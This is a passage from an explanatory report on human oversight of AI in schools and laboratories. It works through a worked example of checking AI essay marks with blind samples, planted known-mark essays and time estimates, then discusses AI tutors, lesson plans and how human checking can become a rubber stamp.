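1. The teacher and a colleague separately mark the same 30 essays, chosen at random, before seeing the AI's marks. Wherever they differ by more than two marks, they discuss the essay and agree on one.
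2. They compare the AI's marks with the agreed ones and count how often it is wrong by more than two.
3. The teacher reads the other 90 essays with the AI's marks and comments in front of her. The school mixes in 20 anonymous essays from last year, for which two teachers have already agreed a mark. The AI got ten of these right and ten wrong. The teacher knows that they are in the pile, but not which they are.
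4. If either the AI or the teacher gives an essay 9, 10 or 11, a colleague who has seen neither mark reads it too.
5. The teacher edits each comment until it gives reasons that she can defend herself.
6. If a pupil appeals, someone who has seen no earlier mark reads a clean copy.

The blind marking in the first step has the best evidence, since the Greek teachers corrected only about half of the error in a wrong mark. The old essays are a form of planted error, which can measure checking but may not improve it. Steps 4 to 6 rest on argument. An error of two marks matters most when it decides whether a pupil passes. Ersozlu and colleagues' assessors found they had to slow down at such boundaries because a fluent draft could hide a weak justification.

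Suppose the AI is wrong on 6 of the 30 essays in the sample, or 20%. With so few essays, the true rate could be from 8% to 39%. The teacher's blind marks are wrong on 3 of the 30, or 10%, though this slightly understates her error rate because she helped to decide the agreed marks. Among the old essays, she corrects 5 of the AI's 10 wrong marks and changes 1 of its 10 right marks to a wrong one.

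Her catch rate is therefore 50% and her false override rate 10%. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, the share of wrong marks after her review is:

0.2 × (1 − 0.5) + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18, or 18%

On the 90 essays, the AI alone would make about 18 errors, the teacher checking its marks would make about 16, and the teacher marking alone would make about 9. She should therefore decide on each mark before seeing the AI's. The AI can still draft the comments, and essays can get a second reading when the two marks differ widely.

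A real school should not change its procedure because of ten essays, since the teacher's true catch rate could be anywhere from 19% to 81%. If several teachers repeated the exercise and together corrected half of 100 wrong marks, the range would narrow to between 40% and 60%, though it would describe the department as a whole rather than each teacher.

The times in the table are estimates. Without AI, the teacher needs seven minutes to read an essay and decide on a mark, and three to write a comment. Editing the AI's comment takes one minute. If she sees the AI's mark, reading and marking take five minutes, about as large a saving as for the readers of brain scans. The colleague also takes seven minutes per essay. The two of them discuss a third of the sample, for three minutes per essay. Of the 120 essays, 20 are borderline, and there are four appeals of 15 minutes each.

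| Task | First time | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher marks the sample blind and edits comments | 4 h (30 essays) | 1 h 20 min (10 essays) |
| Colleague marks the sample blind | 3 h 30 min | 1 h 10 min |
| Both discuss disagreements | 1 h | 20 min |
| Teacher reads the rest with the AI's marks | 9 h | 11 h |
| Teacher marks old essays | 1 h 40 min (20 essays) | 50 min (10 essays) |
| Colleague marks borderline essays not in the sample | 1 h 45 min | 2 h 5 min |
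| Appeals | 1 h | 1 h |
| **Total** | **21 h 55 min** | **17 h 45 min** |

Marking everything without AI, with the same borderline checks and appeals, would take 23 hours 20 minutes. The procedure saves less than an hour and a half the first time and about five and a half hours in later rounds. If the teacher always decides on her own mark first, a later round takes about 20 hours 35 minutes, which saves nearly three hours. These estimates exclude the time to set up the system and write good marking criteria.

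A school could save about nine more hours in later rounds by accepting the AI's mark for every essay outside the sample and the borderline group without anyone reading those essays. This might be reasonable for low-stakes work, but the school would no longer be using the AI as a tool.

A pupil can use the reason for a mark if it refers to the essay and the criteria. For example, the teacher might say, "Your second paragraph blames the alliances for the war but gives no evidence, and a 13 needs evidence for each cause." The pupil can dispute that by pointing to a sentence the teacher missed. To check that the reason is her own, the teacher can cover the AI's comment and try to explain the mark without it.

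Swanson and one of his school's administrators agreed that a teacher should re-mark a contested grade by hand. Giving the essay to someone else is safer, because a teacher who remembers her own mark and the AI's may be influenced by either. The school should also look for patterns in successful appeals. If two pupils lost marks because a scan cut off the last line, someone should check every other scan for the same fault.

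### Lesson plans and tutors

Lesson planning is easier to control, because the teacher normally reads a plan before using it and can change it during the lesson. The main risk is a mistake on a worksheet that thirty pupils then learn. A teacher can prevent most such mistakes by doing the exercises herself and looking up any fact she isn't sure of. The AI Act does not list lesson planning as high-risk, so this advice is based on argument rather than on the Act.

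An AI tutor cannot be a tool in the same sense, because its explanations reach the pupil before anyone qualified has judged them. A school can still keep meaningful human control over it. Teachers can supply the tutor with solutions and common mistakes, as they did for the hint-giving tutor in Turkey. They can also read a sample of the conversations and regularly test pupils without AI. There is good evidence for such tests, because the Turkish pupils couldn't tell how much they had learned. If the tutor also evaluates pupils to decide what they learn next, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will normally apply.

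### Control in name only

A school or laboratory can adopt all of these procedures on paper and still leave the decisions to the AI. The easiest way to find out is to compare the time needed for checking with the time people have for it. Reading 120 essays at seven minutes each takes 14 hours. If the timetable allows only two hours, each essay gets one minute, and the teacher is approving marks without judging the essays. In a laboratory, if agents finish ten analyses a day and each takes three hours to check, the group needs 30 hours of qualified checking every day. The group should run only as many analyses as its members can check. Heidari and Mohseni want journals to limit how many papers each author may submit for much the same reason.

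People also need the power to reject an AI's output. The staff handbook may give a teacher this power, but it can be hard to use in practice, for example if approving a mark takes one click and changing it requires a form and a conversation with the head of department. A doctoral student may be formally free to reject an agent's analysis but feel pressure to accept it because the supervisor has already promised the result to a funder.

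Finally, somebody has to record the AI's output, the person's first judgement if they made one, the final decision and the reason for any change. Without a record, nobody can distinguish a teacher who agreed with 90 marks after reading the essays from one who never opened them. If the AI is wrong on a fifth of essays and a teacher who reads them catches half of its errors, she should correct about nine of the 90 marks. The chance that she would correct none is less than one in 10,000.

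A teacher who knows that the school counts her changes can move a few marks up or down by one without reading anything, so a record full of changes does not prove that she checked carefully either. The old essays help the school test her checking, because it already knows what marks they deserve.
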